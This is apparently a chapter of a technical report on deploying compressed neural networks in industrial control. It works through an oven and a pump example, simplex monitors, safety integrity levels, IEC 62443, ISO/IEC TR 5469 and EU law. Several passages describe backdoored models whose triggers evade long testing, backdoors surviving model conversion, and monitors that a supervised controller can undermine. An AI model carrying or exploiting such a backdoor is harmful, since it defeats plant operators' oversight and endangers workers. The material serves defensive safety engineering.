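### Running inside the control loop

A model inside the control loop controls the actuator directly. At the oven, it would set the heater's power in every PLC cycle, or 6,000 times a minute with a 10-millisecond cycle. CISA warns that problems with such systems can escalate before operators notice them.

The existing safeguards are the watchdog and the limits on the actuator. The watchdog detects a late output but not a wrong one. Limits on heater power don't help much either, because the oven sometimes needs full power.

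The simplex design, which Lui Sha set out in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, is meant for systems that include a complex controller nobody can fully verify. That controller normally runs the process, a simple verified controller is on standby, and a monitor selects which of them commands the actuator.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two programs that sort a list, a fast one that is unverified and a slow one that is proven correct. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not change them, and checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. The system therefore returns a correct list whatever the fast program does.

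Checking a control command is harder because often nobody can determine whether it is the right one. The monitor can still predict the state that the command would lead to and reject the command if that state might be unstable. Otherwise, it accepts the complex controller's command without confirming that it is right. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler controller can handle. The simpler controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years.

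The monitor has to switch to the simple controller early enough for that controller to recover. Suppose the oven must never exceed 210 °C. At full power it heats up by 5 °C a minute, and after the heater switches off, the temperature rises by another 6 °C. The monitor reads the temperature every 12 seconds, and the oven can gain 1 °C between readings. The monitor therefore has to switch at 203 °C. If it waited until 210 °C, the oven would reach at least 216 °C.

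### Two experiments with the simplex design

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built the design around two small neural networks. They ran each network and its safety software on the same chip, separated by a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into several isolated ones.

The first network, with 769 parameters, balanced an upright pendulum. For every combination of angle and speed, the researchers computed an instability index, which stays below 1 wherever the simple controller should be able to recover. The monitor checked the index every 2 milliseconds and switched control from the network to the simple controller when the index reached 1. It returned control to the network only once the index had fallen to 0.1, which prevented rapid switching between the two. When somebody pushed the pendulum hard, the simple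 controller took over and steadied the pendulum.

A command was due every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured exchanges with the network took 3.98 milliseconds. The monitor judged only the current state, although a full guarantee requires predicting and judging the state that the next command would produce. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction because it would take computing time and because their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious.

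The second network steered a small rover along a corridor. The safety software independently detected the walls with a laser scanner and reduced the permitted speed in steps as the rover approached them. The network could normally command at most 1 metre a second. In a simulated attack, the researchers doubled its output. The safety software cut the speed near the walls, and the rover reached the end of the 20-metre course without an emergency stop.

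This is encouraging, but the side zones had a weakness. The researchers kept them small to avoid false stops in a corridor about two metres wide, and justified this partly by the network's speed limit of 1 metre a second, which the attack removed. A monitor shouldn't rely on a property of the component it supervises, and one successful run doesn't show that the small zones are adequate at double the speed. The researchers also didn't test false scanner readings, which would have misled both the monitor and the network.

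Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out another drawback. The complex controller can work only where engineers have certified that the simple one can recover, so a very cautious estimate of that region keeps the model out of use much of the time. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority rather than verifying the controller. At the oven, the monitor would keep the temperature below 210 °C but let the model hold it at 195 °C.

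If the model runs in a separate module, the plant's existing PLC can serve as the monitor and run the simple controller, which may be the control program the plant used before adding the model. Sha's first condition, that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple one, is harder to meet when both run in the same process on an industrial PC. A malformed model file that corrupts memory or causes an infinite loop could then disable the simple controller too.

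### Taking part in a safety function

The oven also has an independent cut-out, with its own sensor, logic and relay, that disconnects the heater at 210 °C regardless of the setpoint. The cut-out would still work if an intruder removed the PLC's limits and set the oven to 240 °C, but it would not act at 195 °C.

In the other arrangements, this separate system can catch the model's errors. If the model is part of the safety function, its output goes through the safety logic to the relay, and little besides mechanical protection and the emergency stop can catch an error.

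The risk of overheating depends heavily on how engineers combine the model with the conventional cut-out. Suppose the cut-out fails to act in one dangerous situation out of 100, the model misses one in 10, and these failures are independent. If either can switch off the heater, the oven overheats only when both fail, which happens in one situation out of 1,000. If both must agree before the heater switches off, the oven overheats in about 11 situations out of 100, compared with one in 100 for the cut-out alone.

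The difference is even greater under attack. An attacker who blocks the model's output disables the whole shutdown function if the model and the cut-out must agree, but leaves the cut-out working as before if either can act alone. A model may therefore trigger additional shutdowns, even if some are unnecessary, but it should not be able to prevent or delay a shutdown.

Installing several copies of the model doesn't solve the problem, because they share the same faults. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for safety-critical engineering, the main concern about simultaneous failures in nuclear plants is software faults shared by identical copies, and the usual defence is to use different designs. Three copies of one 8-bit network would all vote for the same wrong class if they received the same manipulated input, and any backdoor would be present in all three. *Synergistic Simplex*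 (2026) also recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor, because faults in learned components tend to occur together.

CISA thinks that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently, and that large language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions. It is less definite about small networks, and its examples for level 1 include models that help a controller maintain a known safe state. Certification is a further obstacle.

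### What older equipment adds

Many plants use communication protocols that don't check who sent a message or whether anyone changed it. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports on interviews that CISA held with operators in sectors including water, energy, chemicals and food. Secure versions have existed since the early 2000s, but upgrading a component can cost as much as it originally did, and operators worry about delays and expired certificates that block important messages.

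The setpoint limits should be in the PLC's program, where they apply to every setpoint the PLC receives. If engineers place them in a gateway between the AI system and the PLC, they apply only to messages that pass through the gateway. An intruder on the PLC's own network could then bypass them by sending a setpoint of 240 °C straight to the controller.

CISA recommends signing messages broadly, so that the receiver can check their origin and detect changes, and encrypting them only where secrecy matters. The added delay is a serious concern for certain messages that protect electrical equipment, because they must arrive within 3 milliseconds. It matters little for the oven, where the setpoint changes by 1 °C a minute. Signing would not stop the request for 195 °C if it came from the real optimizer.

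Industrial equipment stays in service for decades, and plants can change it only during rare shutdowns. According to Smart Industry's *‘Legacy’ cyber risk*, nobody can repair newly discovered flaws in a system that its supplier no longer supports. Even where patches exist, they need testing that plants typically do only for new functions. SANS found that nearly one in five incidents took more than a month to remedy, largely because staff have to check the devices and the process before production resumes.

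A learned model is hard to maintain on this schedule. CISA tells operators to update and validate their models regularly, since changes in the process make the models less accurate. If the supplier retrains the oven's model every three months and the plant shuts down once a year, three of the four versions have to wait for the shutdown or be installed while the plant is running. Engineers also have to convert each version and test the deployed model. Keeping the limits and the fallback controller separate from the model could reduce this work, because engineers would not need to retest those parts when only the model changes.

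Old controllers keep few records, but CISA wants plants to log the inputs and outputs of their AI components. The pump's model outputs four one-byte classes a second, or about 346 kB a day, which is easy to store on a server. Its inputs are two-byte vibration readings that come to about 708 MB a day, which is too much for a microcontroller to keep. A practical compromise would be to save a few seconds of readings whenever the class changes and at random times in between. The random samples matter because if an attacker forces the model to keep reporting "healthy", the class never changes and no readings would otherwise be saved.

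The model, the cloud service, the gateway and the PLC may come from four different companies. If the oven runs at 195 °C all night, each company can show that its own part worked as specified. CISA advises plants to demand details of a product's AI features, a list of its software components and the right to switch those features off. It also wants suppliers to tell customers when they find signs that their AI can give improper advice. These measures don't make any one company responsible for the whole path from the model to the PLC, so the plant has to give one person that responsibility and the authority to disconnect the model.

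### What the joint guidance asks for

CISA and its partners organize their advice under four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and the training that staff need.
2. Consider whether AI suits the intended use in OT, and deal with data, suppliers and integration.
3. Establish governance and assurance, including testing.
4. Embed oversight and fail-safe practices. The introduction words this principle differently, as "safety and security practices".

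The guidance is voluntary. Its second principle is that plant operators should consider whether an established technology would do the job before they choose AI. NSA (2025) summarizes this more strictly, advising the use of AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

Testing should begin on purpose-built equipment, where simple simulations allow quick changes. As the system matures, operators move to more realistic set-ups that include real hardware, and only then to the working plant. The section on testing doesn't mention quantization or the difference between a full-precision and a deployed model. Tests on the real hardware would cover the deployed model anyway, but an operator who stops at simulation might test the full-precision model instead.

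Human oversight should match what the system can do. If the system only advises, the plant can put the recommendations through its existing procedure for approving changes. If AI controls equipment, the agencies want limits on its use without a person involved. If AI updates the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to determine when a person steps in.

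**Fail-safe behaviour** means the process returns to conventional automation or manual operation when the AI fails or its performance drops below a set threshold. Staff need to know how to bypass or replace the AI, and the plant should add the AI's possible failures to its existing safety and incident procedures.

Manual operation is a weak fallback. Few practitioners in the larger SANS survey said they could run their critical processes safely by hand for more than two days, and the agencies warn that reliance on AI erodes manual skills. Conventional automation is therefore more dependable, but only if the plant keeps the old control program installed, tuned and tested after the model takes over.

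### Do zones and conduits leave little risk?

IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. It divides a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the controlled connections between them. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, says that plants following the series "should have little risk from embedded AI". He reasons that the network permits only communication the plant has explicitly allowed, so an AI feature cannot communicate outside its zone without permission.

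The argument is sound for the main danger the article discusses, AI features that send plant data to outsiders or give them access. The attacks in this report also use other routes.

| Attack | What zones and conduits do |
|---|---|
| An AI feature sends plant data to an outside service | Block it, unless a conduit permits the connection |
| An intruder in the office network overwrites a model | Block it, unless a permitted update channel leads to the device |
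| An intruder forges the class that the pump's sensor sends to the PLC | Block it from other zones, but not from within the same zone |
| A supplier delivers a model with a backdoor | Let it in as an approved update |
| An intruder takes over the optimizer and demands 195 °C | Let it through, because the conduit exists to carry setpoints |
| Someone changes what a camera or sensor measures | Nothing, because the attack doesn't use the network |
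| Someone opens the cabinet and copies or disturbs the chip | Nothing, for the same reason |

Zoning is still worthwhile in a plant that uses AI. It deals with the easiest attacks, including those intruders already carry out against exposed controllers. SANS, discussing a 2026 report by the security company Dragos, writes that in plants with a defensible architecture the same intrusions were "slower, louder, and easier to manage". Zoning can also limit the consequences of a backdoor, since a malicious model can't contact equipment outside its zone unless a conduit allows it.

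The remaining risk depends on what the permitted messages can do. At the pump, the worst the model can send is a wrong class, and monthly manual measurements would probably reveal a hidden fault. At the oven, the model is permitted to send any setpoint from 150 to 200 °C. A firewall that can read the protocol could block 240 °C, but it would allow 195 °C, as the PLC would, because that is within the permitted range.

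In the same article, Sean Tufts of the security company Claroty and Mike Carr of Xona Systems recommend measures beyond zoning. Tufts wants plants to validate third-party models before installing them, and Carr wants a person to approve any change that AI recommends for critical infrastructure. Following the whole IEC 62443 series also achieves more than zoning alone, because it includes requirements for suppliers' development processes and for individual components.

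## Safety standards, law and the case for trusting a deployed model

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. The oven's cut-out, for example, prevents overheating only if its sensor, logic and relay all work. Most industrial safety standards build on IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. Engineers wrote it for hardware that wears out and software that follows a specification, and a compressed neural network fits neither description.

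### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Each level limits how often a function may fail dangerously, meaning in a way that leaves people without protection. One scale covers functions that have to act at most once a year, and another, with hourly limits, covers those that act more often or continuously. The last two columns show how much operation without a dangerous failure would support the hourly limit with 95% confidence.

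| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours | Device-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | below 1 in 10 | below 10^−5 | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | below 1 in 100 | below 10^−6 | 3 million | 342 |
| SIL 3 | below 1 in 1,000 | below 10^−7 | 30 million | 3,420 |
| SIL 4 | below 1 in 10,000 | below 10^−8 | 300 million | 34,200 |

The limits mainly concern random hardware failures. Software errors are systematic, meaning the same conditions always produce the same error, and IEC 61508 addresses them with design, review and testing methods that become stricter at each higher level. A network's wrong answers are systematic too, but engineers can't trace them to a faulty line of code and may be tempted to rely on test statistics instead.

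### Counting failure-free hours

If a device fails dangerously at a constant rate λ, the chance that it runs for T hours without a dangerous failure is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10^−6 per hour, the test must last long enough that a device at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a dangerous failure. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives T = 3.0/λ, or about 3 million hours. A single dangerous failure during the test raises the requirement to 4.7 million hours.

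A fleet of 1,000 pumps accumulates 3 million hours in 125 days, but those hours count as evidence only if every pump runs the same deployed model and someone notices each missed fault. The number of hours also overstates the evidence, because the model can miss a fault only when a bearing is failing. If each bearing fails once in five years, as assumed earlier, 3 million hours (342 device-years) include about 68 failing bearings. Passing the test therefore means catching about 68 failing bearings without a miss.

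Catching 29 failing bearings without a miss supports a miss rate below 10%. Supporting a rate below 1% takes 299 bearings without a miss. A waterworks with 100 pumps has about 20 failing bearings a year, so it would need about 15 years to see 299, and the count would start again with each new model. A supplier could gather this evidence faster by fitting damaged bearings to a test rig, if the rig resembles a real pump house closely enough.

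### Why the hours don't cover an attacker

In 3 million hours, the pump's network classifies its input about 43 billion times. Suppose the network contains a backdoor whose trigger is a vibration pattern that never occurs in normal operation. All 43 billion classifications could be correct, and the backdoor would still work whenever an attacker produced the pattern. Testing for longer wouldn't reveal it, because the test inputs come from normal operation and so never include the trigger.

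The calculation also treats failures in different pumps as independent. Random faults in 1,000 pumps would be spread over months or years, but one trigger could affect all of them on the same afternoon. The plant's operator therefore has to make separate arguments about who can reach the model and its inputs, and about what happens if the model gives a wrong answer.

### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

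The main international document on AI in functional safety is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the identical text as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report offers guidance rather than requirements, and notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it.

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by their connection to a safety function. The examples in the last column apply its levels to the oven and the pump.

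| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can decide automatically | A network that switches off the oven's heater |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot decide automatically | A network that checks the cut-out's sensor for drift |
| B1, B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | A tool that helps to design the cut-out's logic |
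| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The optimizer that writes the oven's setpoints |
| D | Separated so well that it cannot affect the safety function | The pump's maintenance monitor |

Level C is easy to overlook. Suppose the oven's cut-out fails one time in 100 and is needed once a year, so the oven overheats about once a century. If a misbehaving optimizer causes the cut-out to be needed ten times a year, without altering the cut-out itself, the oven overheats about once a decade.

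A second scale classifies the technology by how well engineers can assess it. Existing standards are sufficient for Class I, while Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. Parts of one product can belong to different classes. For example, the software libraries that run a network may be Class I. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, deep-learning models are more likely to be Class II or III.

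TR 5469 also counts compilers, libraries and the chip among the elements that a safety assessment has to consider, which suits compressed models well. It covers compression itself in less depth. It presents quantization, pruning and distillation as ways to improve a system and calls for a careful analysis of lost performance. In the experiments described earlier, some models kept their accuracy after conversion but gained a working backdoor, which such an analysis would miss.

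The report also understates the risk from hardware faults. It cites research showing that neural networks are not very vulnerable to random bit errors, but, as shown earlier, a single flipped bit can make a 32-bit weight enormous. The claim is more accurate for 8-bit weights, and only if no attacker is choosing which bits to flip.

A planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. Part 1 contains the requirements, Part 2 guidance (BSI, *New Work Item Proposal*) and Part 3 examples. Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 22440-1* dates the start of the Part 1 project to May 2024. *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, lists Part 1 as a project that began in February 2025 and has only a planned document number. The proposed scope of TS 22440 includes how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system, according to another BSI proposal.

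### What IEC 62443 requires of component makers

IEC 62443, the series behind zones and conduits, also sets requirements for companies that make sensors, controllers and software. Part 4-1 covers product development and requires companies to model threats, set security requirements, review the design, test the result, deal with reported flaws and supply updates. Part 4-2 covers the product's required capabilities, such as identifying users, checking the integrity of its software and protecting its diagnostic ports. The series has four security levels, which describe the attacker's skill and resources. Unlike a SIL, a security level doesn't correspond to a failure rate.

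Secure boot, signed updates and a locked debugging port help the pump's sensor meet Part 4-2, even if the supplier has signed a model with a backdoor. Part 4-2 also requires components to validate inputs used for process control, but a manipulated vibration reading can have the right format and lie within the normal range.

TR 5469 distinguishes inputs that break the software, such as a malformed file that overflows memory, from inputs that lead a correctly running model to a wrong answer. Existing security standards, including IEC 62443, apply to the first kind but are not sufficient for the second. Part 4-1 of IEC 62443 does require manufacturers to manage the risks of components they buy. A careful manufacturer could extend this to pre-trained networks, calibration data and conversion tools, but would have to work out how to test them.

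### European rules and their dates

Three European laws matter for a machine with a learned component: the Machinery Regulation, the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
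| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk rules for listed uses, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: most remaining duties |
| By 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements inside the Machinery Regulation |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products |

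The dates for the Cyber Resilience Act come from the text adopted in 2024. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, a correction moved the Machinery Regulation's original start date of 14 January 2027 by six days.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a directive from 2006. Where the circumstances and risks call for it, control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks that could create a hazard. Manufacturers must also protect safety-critical software and data against corruption. An outside body must assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A model with fixed 8-bit weights doesn't change in service, so manufacturers could dispute whether this phrase covers it.

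The Omnibus moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements, and the European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes that regulation as now the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The new requirements matter for compressed models because they must reflect those of the AI Act, which include, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and manipulated inputs.

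The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules to safety components, defined as components that are meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. Systems meant only for performance optimization, convenience or quality control unrelated to safety have no safety function. The law firm Steptoe stresses in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that a system can still qualify because of the consequences of its failure.

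The pump's monitor probably falls outside the definition, because a missed alarm leaves the pump as safe as it was before the waterworks installed the monitor. The oven's optimizer is a less clear case, because its purpose is efficiency but its failure could start a fire if the oven has no independent cut-out. A separate safeguard may therefore affect a model's legal classification as well as the physical risk.

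A manufacturer that lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed, which may affect municipal waterworks. The amended text doesn't settle whether converting the model again is a significant change. Conversion with new calibration data could make the network miss failing bearings, even though its layout and training stay the same.

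The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, which would include a networked vibration sensor whether or not it has a safety function. Manufacturers must assess the risks, protect the product's integrity, and handle vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. They must also list the product's software components. The list would probably include the inference library but not the source of the calibration data or the converter, which never reaches the device.

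A high-risk AI system that satisfies the EU's Cyber Resilience Act can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. A buyer should therefore check whether the declaration covers attacks on the model or only passwords, updates and open ports.

EU machinery law also covers Northern Ireland in part, because it falls under the Windsor Framework, as an assessment published by the Northern Ireland Assembly shows. In the United States, a federal rule on process safety requires employers with large quantities of hazardous chemicals to review changes to technology and equipment before making them, except for a "replacement in kind". It would be a mistake for a plant to class a reconverted model as such a replacement because the network is nominally the same, given how much conversion can change.

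### An assurance case for the pump monitor

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. Here, the model's output is used only to raise a maintenance alarm. The PLC never starts or stops the pump because of it, and staff measure every bearing by hand once a month.

The claim is that the monitor gives useful early warning of failing bearings, and that a wrong output cannot hide a failing bearing for much more than a month. The argument has three parts:

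1. The deployed model catches most failing bearings early enough to plan a replacement.
2. The model and its preparation code are the versions that the supplier and the waterworks assessed.
3. If the model is wrong or malicious anyway, the control program and the manual measurements limit the harm.

| Supports part | Evidence | Gathered on | Carries over to the deployed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
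| 1 | Accuracy on the supplier's test recordings | Full-precision model | **No** |
| 1 | Accuracy under evasion attacks | Full-precision model | **No** |
| 1 | Backdoor scan without findings | Full-precision model | **No** |
| 1 | Proof that small input changes never alter the class | Full-precision model | **No** |
| 1 | At least 29 different damaged bearings caught without a miss | Device on a pump | Yes |
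| 1 | Running time below 250 milliseconds | Device | Yes |
| 2 | Two independent conversions that match byte for byte | Deployed file | Yes |
| 2 | Signature check when the device starts | Device | Yes |
| 3 | Proof about the control program for every possible input byte | PLC program | Does not depend on the model |
| 3 | Monthly manual measurements | Bearings | Does not depend on the model |

The four items marked "No" are still useful for comparison. An engineer can run the same recordings through both models and count how often the models assign different classes. If they agree on every one of 3,000 independent recordings, the true rate of disagreement on similar recordings is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Most of the supplier's accuracy result then applies to the deployed model.

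The comparison has to cover failing bearings separately. If they make up 1% of the recordings, a disagreement rate of 0.1% could still mean that the deployed model misses one failing bearing in ten. A thousand recordings of the same damaged bearing are also much weaker evidence than recordings of a thousand damaged bearings. Agreement on ordinary recordings doesn't show that the original model's results on the attack tests and the backdoor scan hold for the deployed model. To check that, the engineer has to replay the prepared attacks on the device and scan an exact simulation of the device's integer arithmetic.

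A dishonest supplier is the hardest threat for this case to address, because it could provide a model that passes every test in the first part and matches the approved file in the second. The third part still holds, because the control program and the manual measurements don't depend on the supplier. If the waterworks stopped the monthly measurements to save money, the claim about hidden faults would depend on trusting the supplier.

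### Changes that reopen the case

| Change | What may be different | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New converter version | Rounding, merging of layers | File comparison, agreement test, attack tests, backdoor scan |
| New calibration data | Scales, and the point at which strong vibrations are cut off | The same, with extra recordings of severe damage |
| New chip or new chip routines | Results of the calculation, timing, protection against readout | Agreement test on the device, running time, signature and port checks |
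| Retrained model | Everything the model has learned | All evidence for the first two parts |

If a new converter produces exactly the same file as the old one, nothing on the device has changed and the engineer needs no new evidence. Otherwise, the old version's failure-free hours no longer count as evidence for the new one. After retraining, the waterworks needs another test with 29 damaged bearings, but it can reuse the ones in its store.

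New sensors, new mountings and changes to the preparation code are also reasons to reopen the case, because they change the model's input. The most important reason may be a new use of the model's output, even if the model itself stays the same. If an engineer later connects the "failing" output to an automatic pump stop, a false alarm could interrupt the water supply, and the original claim doesn't cover that use.

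This work is hard to keep up in older plants. A sensor could stay in service for 20 years, while its supplier may issue several converter updates a year. Plants could reasonably freeze the model and its tools, accepting only security fixes that leave the model file unchanged.

### In or out of safety functions

The best argument for keeping learned components out of safety functions is that conventional ones already work and are easier to justify. The oven's cut-out has only a few parts, and engineers can list and test the ways they fail. It needs no calibration data, and nobody has to reassess it after a converter update. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 doesn't recommend using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 or above. Engineers would have to test a network on thousands of realistic demands to support a claim that it has a low miss rate, and even those tests would not show how it performs under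 attack.

Supporters of learned components can answer that some hazards have no good conventional detector. A light curtain stops a machine whenever anything crosses the beam. If pallets trigger it all day, workers may bypass it. A camera with a learned model that can tell people from pallets might therefore prevent more injuries, even if it sometimes makes mistakes.

An independent safeguard also makes testing manageable. Suppose the oven is allowed to overheat in at most one of every 1,000 dangerous situations. A network working alone would have to pass 2,995 tests in a row to show that it meets this limit. If the network works alongside the cut-out from the earlier example and the two fail independently, it can miss up to one situation in 10, and showing that takes only 29 successful tests in a row.

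The calculation works for accidents but not for attacks, because an attacker who disables the network leaves the plant with only the cut-out. The plant can therefore credit the network with reducing accidental risk, but the cut-out has to keep the risk acceptable on its own. The usage scale in TR 5469 allows for this arrangement at Level C, which includes AI that provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is "not critical to the level of acceptable risk".

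On those terms, the two positions agree wherever an adequate conventional safeguard exists, as it does for the oven, but they still disagree about hazards that only a learned component can detect. IEC 61508 prioritizes removing a hazard by design over adding guards and protective devices. A fence or a slower machine also has no model weights that an attacker could alter. If neither is practical, the case for using the camera depends on tests of the deployed model under attack, on the actual device and in realistic conditions. Published experiments on compressed models have rarely combined all three.
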